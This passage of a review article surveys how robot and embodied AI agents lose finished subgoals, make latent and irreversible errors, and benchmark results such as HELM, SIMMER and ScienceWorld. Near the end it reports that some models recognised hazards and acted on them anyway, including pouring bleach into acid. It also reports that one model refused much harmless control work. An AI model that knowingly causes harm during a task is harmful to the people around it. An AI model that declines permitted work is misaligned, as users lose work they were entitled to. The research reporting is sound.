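and the chance of losing at least one finished subgoal is

1 − (1 − q)ᴱ

The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. They assume 20 steps per subgoal and a 0.1 percent chance per exposure.

| Subgoals | Steps | Exposures | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 18% |
| 10 | 200 | 900 | 59% |

Doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of exposures by 4.5. In the longer task, 700 of the 900 exposures fall in the second half. The risk per step rises from zero during the first subgoal to about 0.9 percent during the tenth. About 35 percent of the runs that lose something have their first loss in the last quarter of the task, compared with at most 25 percent if the risk were constant.

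The calculation assumes that losses are independent, equally likely and permanent, but none of these assumptions is quite true. A mug behind a closed cabinet door is safer than a fork at the edge of a table. One sweep of an arm can hit several objects at once, which would concentrate the losses in fewer runs. Repair matters most, since if the agent notices and repairs four out of five losses, the chance that at least one remains at the end of the longer task drops from 59 to about 16 percent, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. Placing an easily disturbed item last also reduces the risk, because it is exposed for less time.

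Measured success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than a constant risk per subgoal would predict. *LADDER* (2026) is a benchmark of simulated pick-and-place tasks with one to ten subgoals, in which the longer tasks extend shorter ones in the same scene. On one of its three parts, Dey and colleagues report that GPT-Policy, which uses GPT-6 Astra to choose robot tools, completed 94 percent of tasks with one or two subgoals, 78 percent with three or four, 51 percent with five to seven, and 32 percent with eight to ten. If the shortest tasks average one and a half subgoals and the longest nine, a constant risk per subgoal would give about 68 percent success on the longest, more than twice the actual rate.

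That gap could arise because longer tasks leave more finished work exposed to disturbance, or because they add objects and crowd the table. To tell these explanations apart, a benchmark has to record when a finished subgoal is undone. *LADDER* does this by counting subgoals that a robot completed and later undid as a separate cause of failure.

### HELM: memory, a check before acting and a way back

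The most detailed attempt to deal with forgotten subgoals is by Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *HELM*. They started with OpenVLA, the vision-language-action model, on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks. It failed in 83 of 200 runs, and two annotators labelled every failure independently, using three categories:

- **Memory:** the robot acted in a way that conflicted with a subgoal it had completed more than eight steps earlier, for example by placing an object again or opening an open drawer.
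- **Verification:** it carried out an action that was physically impossible or wrong in the current state, such as reaching for the wrong object.
- **Recovery:** it carried on after a failed action and caused at least one more failure within ten steps.

The reported shares are 41, 33 and 26 percent, which add up to 100. But a run could have several labels, and 18 percent of the failures reportedly had at least two, so the shares should total at least 118 percent if every failure had a label. The percentages may be shares of labels instead of runs. For example, 100 labels spread over 83 failed runs would fit all the figures, and memory errors would then have occurred in about half of the failures. Alternatively, some failures may have had no label. Zeng and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so 41 percent is only a rough guide to how common memory errors are.

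Letting this version of OpenVLA see more past steps raised its success rate from 58.4 percent with the default eight steps to 61.2 percent with 16, 63.8 percent with 32, and 65.1 percent with 64. In one example, the robot put a mug in a cabinet at step 12 and tried to do so again at step 52. A 64-step window would still have included the first placement, so the small gain suggests that having the evidence in view is often not enough to prevent memory errors.

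Telling the model which subgoals were complete worked better. Success rose to 72.4 percent when the researchers took this information from the simulator and added it to the instruction as text, so the model no longer had to work out from old images what it had done.

A real robot has no simulator to ask, so HELM builds a substitute. It leaves OpenVLA unchanged and adds three parts around it.

The memory saves a camera image every 20 steps and whenever a subgoal is completed or a failure is detected. With each image it stores the subgoal, whether the robot completed it, and the positions of the gripper and the objects. Before each action, it finds the three saved images most similar to the current view and adds their records to the model's instruction as text. In the mug example, it retrieved the image from step 12, and the robot went on to the next subgoal.

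The verifier is a small neural network that estimates, before the robot carries out each action, the probability that the action will lead to a failure within five steps. Its inputs are the current image, the most similar saved image, the proposed action and the current subgoal. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 50,000 steps from OpenVLA's runs, counting a step as a failure if the task's progress score dropped within the next five. If the estimate is above 0.65, HELM blocks the action and starts a recovery.

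HELM recovers through a form of rollback. It gives OpenVLA a saved image from before the problem, instructs it to return to that state, and puts the failed subgoal back on the list. The robot has to move back to that state because HELM does not reload the simulator. In one run, a pen had shifted and the verifier estimated the risk of failure at 0.81. The robot returned to the state from five steps earlier and grasped the pen on its second attempt. HELM allows three recovery attempts before it marks the task as failed.

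The table compares the complete system with versions that lack one part. The last column comes from a separate test and gives the share of runs that still completed the whole task after the researchers silently moved an object by up to five centimetres in each direction, or switched the gripper's state, between two subgoals.

| System | Success | Success after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last 8 steps | 58.4% | 12.3% |
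| OpenVLA, last 32 steps | 63.8% | 14.7% |
| OpenVLA, told which subgoals are complete | 72.4% | 28.5% |
| HELM without its memory | 70.3% | 38.4% |
| HELM without its verifier | 73.1% | 41.7% |
| HELM without rollback | 75.2% | 23.1% |
| HELM with forward recovery instead of rollback | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| HELM with a verifier that sees no saved image | 79.2% | 50.1% |
| Complete HELM | 81.5% | 54.2% |

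The memory contributes most to success on ordinary runs, and rollback contributes most after a disturbance. Forward recovery, in which the robot continues from the damaged state, had a success rate of 76.3 percent on ordinary runs. That is only about one point higher than with no rollback, a difference that could be chance. After a disturbance, forward recovery clearly helped, with a success rate of 38.7 percent compared with 23.1 percent without it. Zeng and colleagues consider forward recovery the practical choice for real robots, because rollback assumes that the robot can undo its actions.

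The paper also argues that the verifier depends critically on the memory, but its results are less convincing on this point. Removing the verifier lowers performance by 8.4 points, while removing only the saved image from its inputs lowers it by 2.3. The verifier therefore keeps almost three quarters of its benefit without any memory. Removing both the memory and the verifier lowers performance by 19.1 points, close to the 19.6-point sum of the two separate losses, so the two parts seem to work largely independently, which is useful for anyone who wants to add only one of them.

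All of the tests were in simulation, and the verifier needs new training data for each environment. The paper's headline success rates are 58.4 percent for OpenVLA and 81.5 percent for HELM. These are slightly higher than the averages of the ten individual tasks, 56.8 and 79.6 percent, though the improvement is nearly the same either way.

A more important limit is that the tasks contain little finished work. Zeng and colleagues count five or six subgoals per task, but *LADDER* counts only object placements and finds an average of 1.6 per task in LIBERO-Long, with a maximum of two. A robot that places two objects has at most one finished placement to protect while it works on the other. HELM is therefore good evidence about forgetting, but weaker evidence about a robot that has placed nine objects and is reaching past them for a tenth.

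### What each remedy misses

A longer context can help only if the model uses it. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, advises developers to add history only when the task needs it. Long histories slow the model down and can teach it to rely on cues unrelated to the correct action. Past images also don't show what has changed since they were taken. If the forearm later moves the fork, the earlier image still shows the fork in its place.

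*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that keeps a short written summary of the robot's progress. While the robot approaches a red radio on a coffee table, the summary includes the radio's colour and location. Once the robot arrives, the model shortens the summary to a statement that the robot has moved to the radio and will pick it up next. The model updates the summary only when the current image shows that the active milestone has changed. This guards against recording work that never happened, but a change to an earlier milestone does not trigger an update. Shortening the summary may also remove details needed to put something back where it was.

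Gao and colleagues found that a robot could do worse with a progress memory that advanced after every attempt than with no progress memory. When a grasp fails and the software records it as a success, the robot moves on and finishes one cube short. Their own system advances the memory only after a check. It checks a grasp by testing whether the object rises with the gripper, and a placement by comparing camera images from before and after the release.

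On two simulated counting tasks, adding the checked log raised the success rate of the original model, π0.5, from 42 to 100 percent and from 30 to 84 percent. On a real robot, the rates with the log were 100 and 82 percent, from 50 trials per task. The benchmark's other two tasks contain subgoals that are not marked by a grasp or release, and the system leaves those steps to the original model. The system's average success rate over all four tasks was 56.6 percent, which implies an average of about 21 percent on those two.

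A mistaken check can also make the robot repeat finished work. If the software wrongly rejects a cube that did land in the bin, the robot adds another and makes the count wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore made the check more lenient for the bin than for a flat surface, where the robot can pick the object up again. Before the robot ends the task, the system rechecks only the most recent placement on a flat surface, so an object that was placed earlier and that the robot has since knocked away stays recorded as placed.

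Saved images, as in HELM, have the same weakness, and they are useful only if the system retrieves the right one. HELM's best match was relevant 78 percent of the time. Retrieving the most recent images instead of the most similar ones lowered the success rate from 81.5 to 71.4 percent.

An agent can detect a side effect only by looking at the scene again. *VoLo* (2026), a system that directs robots through long tasks, can give a vision-language model an image from the start of the task, a current image and the original list of subgoals. The model returns the subgoals that still need doing, so placing a fork can go back on the list if the fork has moved. The system makes this comparison only when its monitor triggers replanning, so a disturbance that the monitor misses may never lead to a new plan.

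*FastHarness* (2026) describes a more targeted check. While a robot was sorting toy rabbits, the system detected that the next action would release the third rabbit outside the basket. It confirmed that the first two were still in the basket before continuing with the correction. The run succeeded after another repair.

Looking again has limits too. The camera can't see a mug behind a cabinet door, and opening the door to check adds another movement that can go wrong. In a counting task, the scene may look the same after two repetitions as after three, so the agent needs a log to tell them apart. The models that check the scene also make mistakes. In *LADDER*, vision-language models broke instructions into subgoals with up to 93.1 percent accuracy, but reached at most 70.8 percent when they had to track the state of the scene.

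False alarms are a particular problem here because a robot that wrongly concludes a subgoal has been lost will repeat finished work. If a check is wrong about an intact subgoal 2 percent of the time, a robot that checks ten intact subgoals before it stops has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

A checker also has to distinguish conditions that should last from those that are temporary. One *LADDER* task is to put a spoon on a cloth, then in a pot, then back on the cloth. The robot has to undo the first placement to complete the task, which a rule protecting every finished subgoal would prevent. Other tools can miss it when finished work is wrongly undone. StageTracker, the progress tracker in *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), never re-evaluates a subgoal once it has been reached, and the progress score in *Grana* (2026) still includes credit for completed subtasks when progress on the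 current one falls back to zero.

A log and a new camera image therefore work best together, since the log can list what should still be true and the image can show whether it is. Dey and colleagues instruct their planner to declare a task complete only when every object is verifiably in its destination and the gripper is empty. This final check catches a displaced fork in time to straighten it, but it comes too late for a plate that broke ten minutes earlier if the robot has since used the only spare for something else. That is a reason to check finished work after any nearby movement as well as at the end.

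## Errors that give no warning when they are made

A camera can show that a robot has pushed a fork out of place, but some errors leave no visible trace. If a robot slices lettuce on a board that has just held raw chicken, the lettuce looks clean and the software records a successful step. Many agents revise their plans only after a step fails, and such an agent will go on to serve the lettuce.

### Why replanning needs an error message

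Planning software usually describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. For example, a robot needs a free hand to grab a bowl, and that hand is full afterwards.

In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used preconditions to let an agent repair its plans. A language model proposes an action, and a program checks whether the action's preconditions hold in the current state. If they do, the agent acts. If one fails, for example because the robot has no free hand, the program sends the model a corrective prompt describing the problem, and the model proposes a remedy, such as putting something down. *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach* (2026) describes a similar cycle with fixed error types, including objects out of reach and objects out of view.

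On 100 household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, corrective prompts raised the share of executable plans from 73 percent to between 96 and 99 percent. Human judges considered 38 percent of the plans correct without the prompts and at most 50 percent correct with them. When a version of SayCan could choose only executable actions, all of its plans were executable but only 29 percent were correct. The language models in these tests are now four years old, but even with a better model, this method would miss errors that leave a plan executable, because it sends a corrective prompt only when an action's precondition fails.

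Before a robot slices lettuce, its software checks that the knife is in its hand and the lettuce is on the board. The software does not check what the board touched earlier, so the robot can slice lettuce on a dirty board without any warning. If an engineer added a clean board to the preconditions, the same mistake would stop the robot with an error message. Whether an error is latent therefore depends on what the software checks as well as on what the agent does.

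Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, measured how much the rates of the two kinds of error can differ. They wrote dangers into their planning tasks as conditional effects, which occur only in certain states. For example, putting a knife on a table adds to a danger count only if a child is near the table. The task description given to the planner mentions the child but not the rule or the count. On 1,044 hard tasks, the best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a working plan only 0.4 percent of the time, but more than 28 percent of its plans were dangerous. Replanning after failed preconditions could have helped only with the 0.4 percent.

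A plan can also be too vague. *Enhancing Robustness in Language-Driven Robotics* (2024) describes steps whose stated subgoal falls short of what the task needs. The robot does what the step describes and appears to have succeeded, but the world is not in the state the next step requires. To fix this, the paper has the planner state each step's expected outcome in advance, so that a program can check the outcome as well as the preconditions. Software agents have the same problem, as when Pai and Xian's tools accepted a wrongly copied number and continued the calculation with it.

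The term "latent failure" comes from the psychologist James Reason's work on industrial accidents. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains his distinction between active failures, which are errors by frontline workers, and latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed designs. In Reason's account, different people usually make the two kinds of error. In research on robot plans, the same agent makes the latent error and is later affected by it, and it could in principle have known better.

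### SIMMER's simulated kitchen

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests how often language models make such errors in cooking plans. Its kitchen is a set of definitions and rules, with no physics simulation. The 77 actions and 262 objects come from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables, and allow about 46,800 sensible combinations. GPT-5.4, also one of the models tested, drafted most of the definitions, and the researchers corrected them.

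Each object has a location, fixed properties such as "grabbable" or "protein", and states that can change, such as "raw" or "clean". The 100 tasks range from yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes and average 26.6 actions and 31.5 objects each. The model receives the task and a specification of the kitchen, including the starting state of every object, and writes a complete plan that ends with serving the dish.

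A program called a state machine then works through the plan line by line and keeps a record of the robot and every object. It works in two phases:

1. **During the plan**, it checks each action's preconditions and logs any violation. It then updates the record, including changes that no precondition mentions, such as contamination that passes from raw meat to a surface.
2. **After the plan**, it searches the final state for problems that the robot never resolved, such as contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food, or a stove left on.

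Violations in the first phase, such as chopping without a knife, are immediate failures. Problems found in the second phase are latent failures. Lu and colleagues call a latent failure irreversible if no later action can fix it. Forgetting to salt a soup is a latent but reversible failure, because the robot can add salt later.

This design allows hidden errors to be counted, but only those that someone has anticipated. The researchers' example of a latent failure is a cake made without baking powder, which goes into the oven normally but doesn't rise. The published pseudocode has no check for a missing ingredient, so a plan can count as error-free and still produce a flat cake. The pseudocode also assigns every latent failure to the step after the last one, regardless of when the robot made the mistake. SIMMER can therefore measure how common latent failures are, but not how early in a plan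 they begin.

### The contaminated cutting board

In Lu and colleagues' main example, a robot prepares chicken and a salad, and every action meets its preconditions. The last column of the table adds what the robot could still do at each point.

| Action | Reported result | Hidden change | What could still save the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice raw chicken on the board | Success | The board becomes contaminated | Washing the board or using another one |
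| Cook the chicken | Success | The chicken becomes safe, but the board does not | Washing the board or using another one |
| Slice the vegetables on the same board | Success | The contamination passes to the vegetables | Starting again with other vegetables, if there are any |
| Serve the salad | Success | None | Nothing |

The program records contamination as it spreads. The chicken has the property "protein" and is raw, so the board it touches gains the state "contaminated". Any food that touches the board afterwards becomes contaminated too. The program gives no warning, and the failure appears only in the final search.

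The robot leaves the board unwashed and has until the third action to correct this mistake. Lu and colleagues treat the error as irreversible from then on, because nothing removes the bacteria from the vegetables. But the final search counts contamination only if the robot serves the food uncooked, so the same vegetables in a soup would cause no failure. Spare vegetables would also keep the task possible, as a spare plate would after the first one broke, provided that the robot noticed the problem. The paper doesn't describe a search for ways to recover from each failure, so its counts of irreversible failures are better read as counts of serious ones.

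### How often the plans failed

Lu and colleagues ran six models in March 2026. In the table, the first number is how many of the 100 plans had at least one failure of that kind, and the number in brackets is the average number of failures per plan. The last column, which follows from the others, counts the plans that had latent failures but no immediate ones, and so would have run to the end without an error message.

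| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Latent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 (2.86) | 74 (1.75) | 56 (1.11) | 24 (0.55) | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 (2.47) | 66 (1.97) | 32 (0.50) | 20 (0.24) | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 (3.70) | 85 (2.64) | 29 (1.06) | 28 (1.03) | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 (6.53) | 99 (5.44) | 52 (1.09) | 45 (0.94) | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 (6.54) | 96 (4.88) | 48 (1.66) | 36 (1.46) | 3 |
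| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 (6.15) | 99 (4.42) | 46 (1.73) | 34 (1.46) | 0 |

The paper's discussion reports latent failures in 29 to 52 percent of plans, but its results and abstract give the upper figure as 56 percent.

Across all six models, 81 plans had no immediate failure, but 38 of them (47%) had a latent one, meaning they looked flawless during execution but were unsafe or incomplete at the end. Most of the 81 plans came from the three proprietary models, since the other three hardly ever wrote a plan without an immediate failure.

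Skill at writing executable plans poorly predicted latent failures. GPT-5.4 had the fewest immediate failures per plan but the most plans with latent failures. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, among 18 open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of working plans by an average of 27 percentage points but the tendency to avoid danger by only 4.5.

Most latent failures in SIMMER came from contamination and similar changes that spread through contact. Other plans left out precautions that recipes take for granted, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking it. The rest omitted cleanup steps after the dish was ready, such as turning off the oven or closing the fridge. Two annotators sorted the failures into these groups and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

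Two of the groups consist largely of things the robot did not do. Omissions are hard to detect because there is no faulty action for software to flag. *PASTABench* (2026), which tests whether language models can spot risks in a record of events, found that omissions were the hardest category for every model. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored only 23.3 percent on the benchmark's "Good" measure for omissions.

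### What feedback fixed, and what it made worse

In SIMMER's main test, the models write their plans without seeing any results, which is not how most robot agents work. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-5.4 with feedback from the simulator after every step, using Inner Monologue and ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and single actions. The table compares failures per plan for these two methods and for methods that produce the whole plan in advance.

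| Method | Feedback | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | No | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Prompt with examples of latent failures | No | 1.06 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 32% |
| Self-Refine | No | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Counterfactual foresight | No | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54% |
| Inner Monologue | Yes | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 | 15% |
| ReAct | Yes | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |

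Compared with the plain prompt, ReAct removed almost all immediate failures, the kind that error messages report. Latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan, and the irreversible ones among them rose from 0.55 to 0.76. About three quarters of the increase was therefore in reversible failures, such as appliances left on. Slightly fewer plans were free of errors with ReAct.

Lu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that replanning adds actions and that each added action is another chance to spread contamination or leave something switched on. Choosing one action at a time may also make it harder to order the work safely. In one of their examples, the plain GPT-5.4 plan has the agent pick up raw bacon at step 14 and then, with unwashed hands, pick up bread at step 46. In a better plan, the agent would handle the bread first. An agent that notices the problem at step 46 can still wash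 its hands, but it can no longer change the order.

An independent benchmark seems to contradict this result, because feedback made the agent both more successful and safer. *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) compared plans written in one go with plans made step by step using feedback (ReAct). On 100 tasks in VirtualHome, GPT-4.1 mini completed 10 with one-go plans, 8 of them safely, and 47 with ReAct, 30 of them safely. On 50 tasks from BEHAVIOR, ReAct raised safe completions from 32 to 60 percent.

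Sadhu and colleagues count a run as safe only if it also completes the task, whereas SIMMER counts latent failures in every plan, finished or not. In VirtualHome, only 13 percent of the plans written in one go could run. Feedback produced more safe runs largely because it produced more finished ones. Among the finished runs in VirtualHome, the unsafe share went from 2 in 10 without feedback to 17 in 47 with it, which shows no sign of improvement.

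An agent has less need of a warning if it already knows the safety rules. Sadhu and colleagues' prompts also contained such rules, such as turning off appliances at the end. When the researchers removed the rules from the BEHAVIOR tasks, the share of tasks that ReAct completed safely fell from 60 to 28 percent, while the share it completed, safely or not, fell only from 60 to 44 percent.

In preliminary tests on *CAPSafe*, a third benchmark (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), ReAct did not significantly improve on writing the plan in advance. The agent knew the full state of the kitchen from the start, so feedback could add little information. In all these studies, messages about failed preconditions did not remove latent failures. The finding that such feedback increases them comes from one model in one simulator.

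### Counterfactual foresight

If the environment gives no warning, the agent can try to produce one itself. Lu and colleagues' method, counterfactual foresight, is a longer prompt that tells the model to imagine the result of each action before adding it to the plan. The model goes through these checks:

- **State:** what the robot is holding, where it is, and which containers and appliances are open or on.
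- **Preconditions:** whether the action is possible in that state.
- **Effects:** what the action changes, and whether the next intended action will still be possible.
- **Hidden hazards:** whether the action creates a risk, especially to food safety.
- **End of the plan:** whether every object is in its proper and safe state.

If a check fails, the model changes the action before moving on. All of this happens in the model's own output, without a simulator. The approach uses the language model's existing knowledge of kitchens instead of training a separate model to predict outcomes.

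With the new prompt, 54 percent of GPT-5.4's plans were error-free, up from 13 percent. In the bacon example, the revised plan dealt with the bread and parmesan first, picked up the bacon at step 27 and turned off the stove at step 52.

Lu and colleagues also tested the two main parts of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Tracking the state reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures almost unchanged at 1.13. The safety checks halved latent failures, from 1.11 to 0.55, but reduced immediate ones only slightly, to 1.57. With both parts, the figures fell to 0.47 and 0.34. An accurate record of where everything is thus does little to prevent contamination unless the model also checks what the record implies for safety.

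The size of the gain is uncertain because two of the six models had different reasoning settings with the foresight prompt. GPT-5.4 used low reasoning effort with the plain prompt and high effort with foresight, and Claude Opus 4.6 had extended thinking switched on only for foresight. These two models had the largest reductions in latent failures, at 69 and 72 percent, while the other four, whose settings did not change, improved by 16 to 26 percent. Extra reasoning may explain part of the difference, but the two models may also be better at following such a prompt. The test of the separate parts cannot settle the question because the paper's list of settings doesn't specify the reasoning effort for that test.

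The prompt also names hazards that the benchmark tests, such as using one cutting board for raw protein and vegetables, touching ready-to-eat food after unwashed fruit, and serving uncooked eggs. Naming hazards is a sensible way to instruct a kitchen robot, but the benchmark then provides little evidence about whether an agent would avoid hazards that nobody has listed.

Self-Refine, in which the model writes a plan and then revises it once with a checklist, did about as well as foresight against latent failures. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.40 latent failures per plan with Self-Refine and 0.34 with foresight, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.26 and 0.30. For both models, slightly fewer plans had a latent failure with Self-Refine. Foresight's clear advantage was in immediate failures, which an agent with feedback could correct anyway. A designer who already uses ReAct might gain more from adding a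 safety checklist than state tracking, but Lu and colleagues did not test that combination.

The paper's significance tests don't quite match its main results. In the main results, foresight reduced GPT-5.4's latent failures by 0.77 per plan and its irreversible failures by 0.25. The table of significance tests lists differences of 0.58 and 0.18, and the second is only just significant (p = 0.046). The reduction in latent failures is convincing on either set of figures, but the reduction in irreversible failures is less certain.

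### Knowing about a hazard and acting on it

Models might make latent errors because they don't know that raw chicken contaminates a board, or because they know it but don't apply it while planning. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation.

Farag and colleagues first asked models whether single actions were safe in a given kitchen, then had them plan whole tasks in kitchens with 12 hazards on average. Some hazards arise during the task, such as a metal spoon already inside the microwave, and others remain afterwards, such as a burner left on. Every task has a safe solution. Qwen3-32B recognised 92 percent of the unsafe actions, but at most 51 percent of its plans were free of hazards. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99 percent of the unsafe actions. With an ordinary prompt, it completed 93 percent of the tasks, but only 36 percent of all tasks safely.

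Gemini 3 Pro's safe completions rose to 78 percent, the best result of the nine models, when it was given written guidelines and examples of safe plans and asked to review its own plan. The review made GPT-5 mini's plans safer but reduced its completed tasks from 80 to 61 percent and its safe completions from 53 to 48 percent.

*SafetyALFRED* (2026) reports the same gap for models that work from images. In a manual review of 162 responses, the most common error was to ignore, during the task, a hazard that the model had identified when asked about it directly. The model often left the hazard out of its description of the scene.

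Timing also affects how likely a model is to take a precaution. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than SIMMER, ties each safety condition to a risky action and checks it at that point in the task. In one task, a robot has to put an apple on a plate that turns out to be stained. If it puts the apple down first and wipes the plate afterwards, the final scene looks fine, so a check at the end would miss the error. Precautions due before a risky action matter most when the harm can't be undone, and models were worse at these than at precautions due afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 91 percent of the conditions due after a risky action, such as turning off a stove, but only 30 percent of those due before one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 82 and 17 percent.

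Asking the models to list the risks before planning raised the share of precautions that Gemini 2.5 Pro took before risky steps to 63 percent, with little effect on its task performance. GPT-4o's share rose to 45 percent, but the proportion of tasks it completed fell from 81 to 54 percent. When the prompt spelled out the exact safety conditions, both models met more than 91 percent of them overall, so they could plan a precaution once they knew it was needed.

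These models are now at least a year old, and Lu, Zhang and Zhang ran their SIMMER tests in March 2026. The newest tests suggest that the gap between recognising a hazard and avoiding it has narrowed for some models but not closed. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in 91 hazardous household scenes. When asked, ten of the agents judged more than 87 percent of the instructions risky, but when they controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70 percent of the runs. In about half of the runs that caused harm, the agent never mentioned the hazard or the victim. The hazard in these scenes is visible from the start and the task has no safe solution, so the tests measure whether an agent stops, not whether it foresees a delayed effect.

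*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) includes one task that comes closer to a delayed error. A simulated laboratory robot knocks over a bacterial culture during one job, and the next instruction is to put a tube in the rack. The tube is standing in the spill. The robot can still pick it up, so no precondition fails, but doing so spreads the culture. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never reached this point because they had declined the earlier job. The other four models, Claude Fable 5.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, moved the tube in 39 of 40 runs, in some cases perhaps only after an operator had pressed them to.

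Across all eleven of Alt's tasks, the models flagged the hazard before acting in 73 percent of unsafe runs. In one such run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its final report, and then poured the bleach. The two GPT models acted unsafely in at most 10 percent of runs in any setting, but they also tended to avoid harmless work. When GPT-6 Astra operated the robot, it left 28 percent of the safe control tasks unfinished.

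## Choices that cannot be taken back, and predicting their results first

Some irreversible errors, unlike the contaminated lettuce, are obvious at once. If a laboratory robot pours the wrong liquid into its only sample, the next image may show the damage, but the robot cannot undo it. In both cases, feedback after the action comes too late, so the agent has to predict the result before it acts.

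### The "focus on" action in ScienceWorld

ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments, has an unusually clear example of a choice that cannot be taken back. *SCIENCEWORLD* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator with ten connected locations, up to 200 types of object and 30 tasks, such as melting ice or finding out whether a fork conducts electricity. The agent has 25 kinds of action, which it can combine with objects in about 200,000 ways. Each task also has 2 to 15 optional subgoals that earn points, so an agent can build up a good score long before it finishes.

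The "focus on" action tells the simulator which object the agent has chosen for the task, without moving anything. Nguyen and Shareghi (2024) explain in *One STEP at a time* that if the agent focuses on an object the task does not allow, it loses 100 points and the task resets. The attempt ends with a score of −100. No agent can recover from a wrong focus, because the rules include no action that cancels it.

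In the friction task, the agent experiments with inclined planes and gives its answer by focusing on one of them. Suppose an agent finds the planes, slides a block down each, and has earned 80 of 100 points by the time it knows how the planes compare. The correct answer is in its record, and it can repeat the measurement as often as the step limit allows. But it then confuses the planes' names and focuses on the wrong one, which changes its score from 80 to −100.

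The 80-point figure is invented, and the losses that Nguyen and Shareghi describe came earlier in the task. In their example, the agent must find a thermometer and then measure the temperature of an unknown substance, which it knows is in the living room. CLIN, an agent that keeps written lessons from earlier attempts, went straight to the substance and received the penalty at step 8. A version of Nguyen and Shareghi's own agent, STEP, did the same at step 14. Both had fewer than 15 points then.

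These agents chose the right substance too early. Their written lessons made the problem worse. One hint, that focusing on the substance might contribute to the task, was true but left out that the thermometer came first. The full version of STEP avoided the error with a planner that gave the acting part of the agent one subtask at a time, starting with the thermometer. Over 18 tasks, removing the planner lowered the average score by 10.9 points and the success rate by 16.7 points.

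### Materials that are used up

"Focus on" is a rule of the simulator and doesn't correspond to a physical change in the objects. ScienceWorld also simulates physically irreversible changes. Certain substances form a new substance when an agent mixes them in a container, as salt and water become salt water. An agent that mixes the wrong two paints uses up both, and may no longer be able to complete the task unless there is more paint in the house.

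Heat can cause reversible and irreversible changes. Ice that melts on the stove can be refrozen, but an object that catches fire turns to ash unless the agent puts the fire out in time. A hot object inside a wooden cupboard may set the cupboard on fire and heat other things in the room. An agent can also lose something it needs by doing nothing. For example, a plant dies if nobody waters it, and a check that examines only the agent's actions would miss that loss.

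Focusing on the wrong object ends the attempt at once, but an agent that uses up paint it will need later may continue for dozens of steps before reaching the one that requires it. Using up the paint is therefore a latent failure as well as an irreversible one.

### How a score can hide the loss

When an agent makes a critical mistake, Nguyen and Shareghi record the highest positive score it had reached before the mistake instead of the −100. The table shows the effect on three invented runs.

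| Run | Final score in the simulator | Score under STEP's convention | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Reaches 80, then focuses on the wrong object | −100 | 80 | No |
| Reaches 80, then runs out of steps | 80 | 80 | No |
| Average | 27 | 87 | 1 of 3 |

The second and third runs look the same under STEP's convention, even though the third agent could have continued with more steps and the second had thrown away its progress.

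Leaving the −100 penalty out of the average is useful because the score then shows how far an agent got and doesn't depend heavily on an arbitrary number. But readers can't tell from STEP's average score of 67.4 how many attempts ended in a wrong focus. They would need a separate count of those attempts.

Nguyen and Shareghi also give each agent five attempts at a task and keep the best score. If an agent had an independent 50 percent chance of choosing the wrong object in each attempt, it would choose wrongly in all five only about 3 percent of the time. Keeping the best score makes sense in a study of learning, because the agent carries lessons from one attempt to the next, but a robot with only one sample cannot try again.

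### Acting several times without looking

An agent is more likely to make an irreversible mistake when it commits to several actions at once. Many agents do this to save time, because each new decision requires another run of a large model. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out again.

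In one example, a model miscounts the pushes and commits to four moves: left, left, left and up. The third move drives a box into a corner, which makes the puzzle impossible, and the fourth takes the player into a wall. The model might have caught the miscount by checking the puzzle after the second move, but after the third it was too late. Frequent observation helps only if the error becomes visible before the damaging move.

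Li and colleagues trained a vision-language model to choose when to make its next observation. At each decision, the model proposes eight actions, and an added component chooses whether to carry out the first one, two, four or eight before the next observation. An attempt fails if the model uses up its limited number of decisions before finishing the task. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards the model for carrying out long blocks of actions except where the task requires short ones.

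The table compares this method, PACE, with the best block length for each setting, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. Both use the same trained model.

| Setting | Best fixed length | PACE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle | 45.3% | 60.9% | 15.6 |
| Sokoban | 32.8% | 35.9% | 3.1 |
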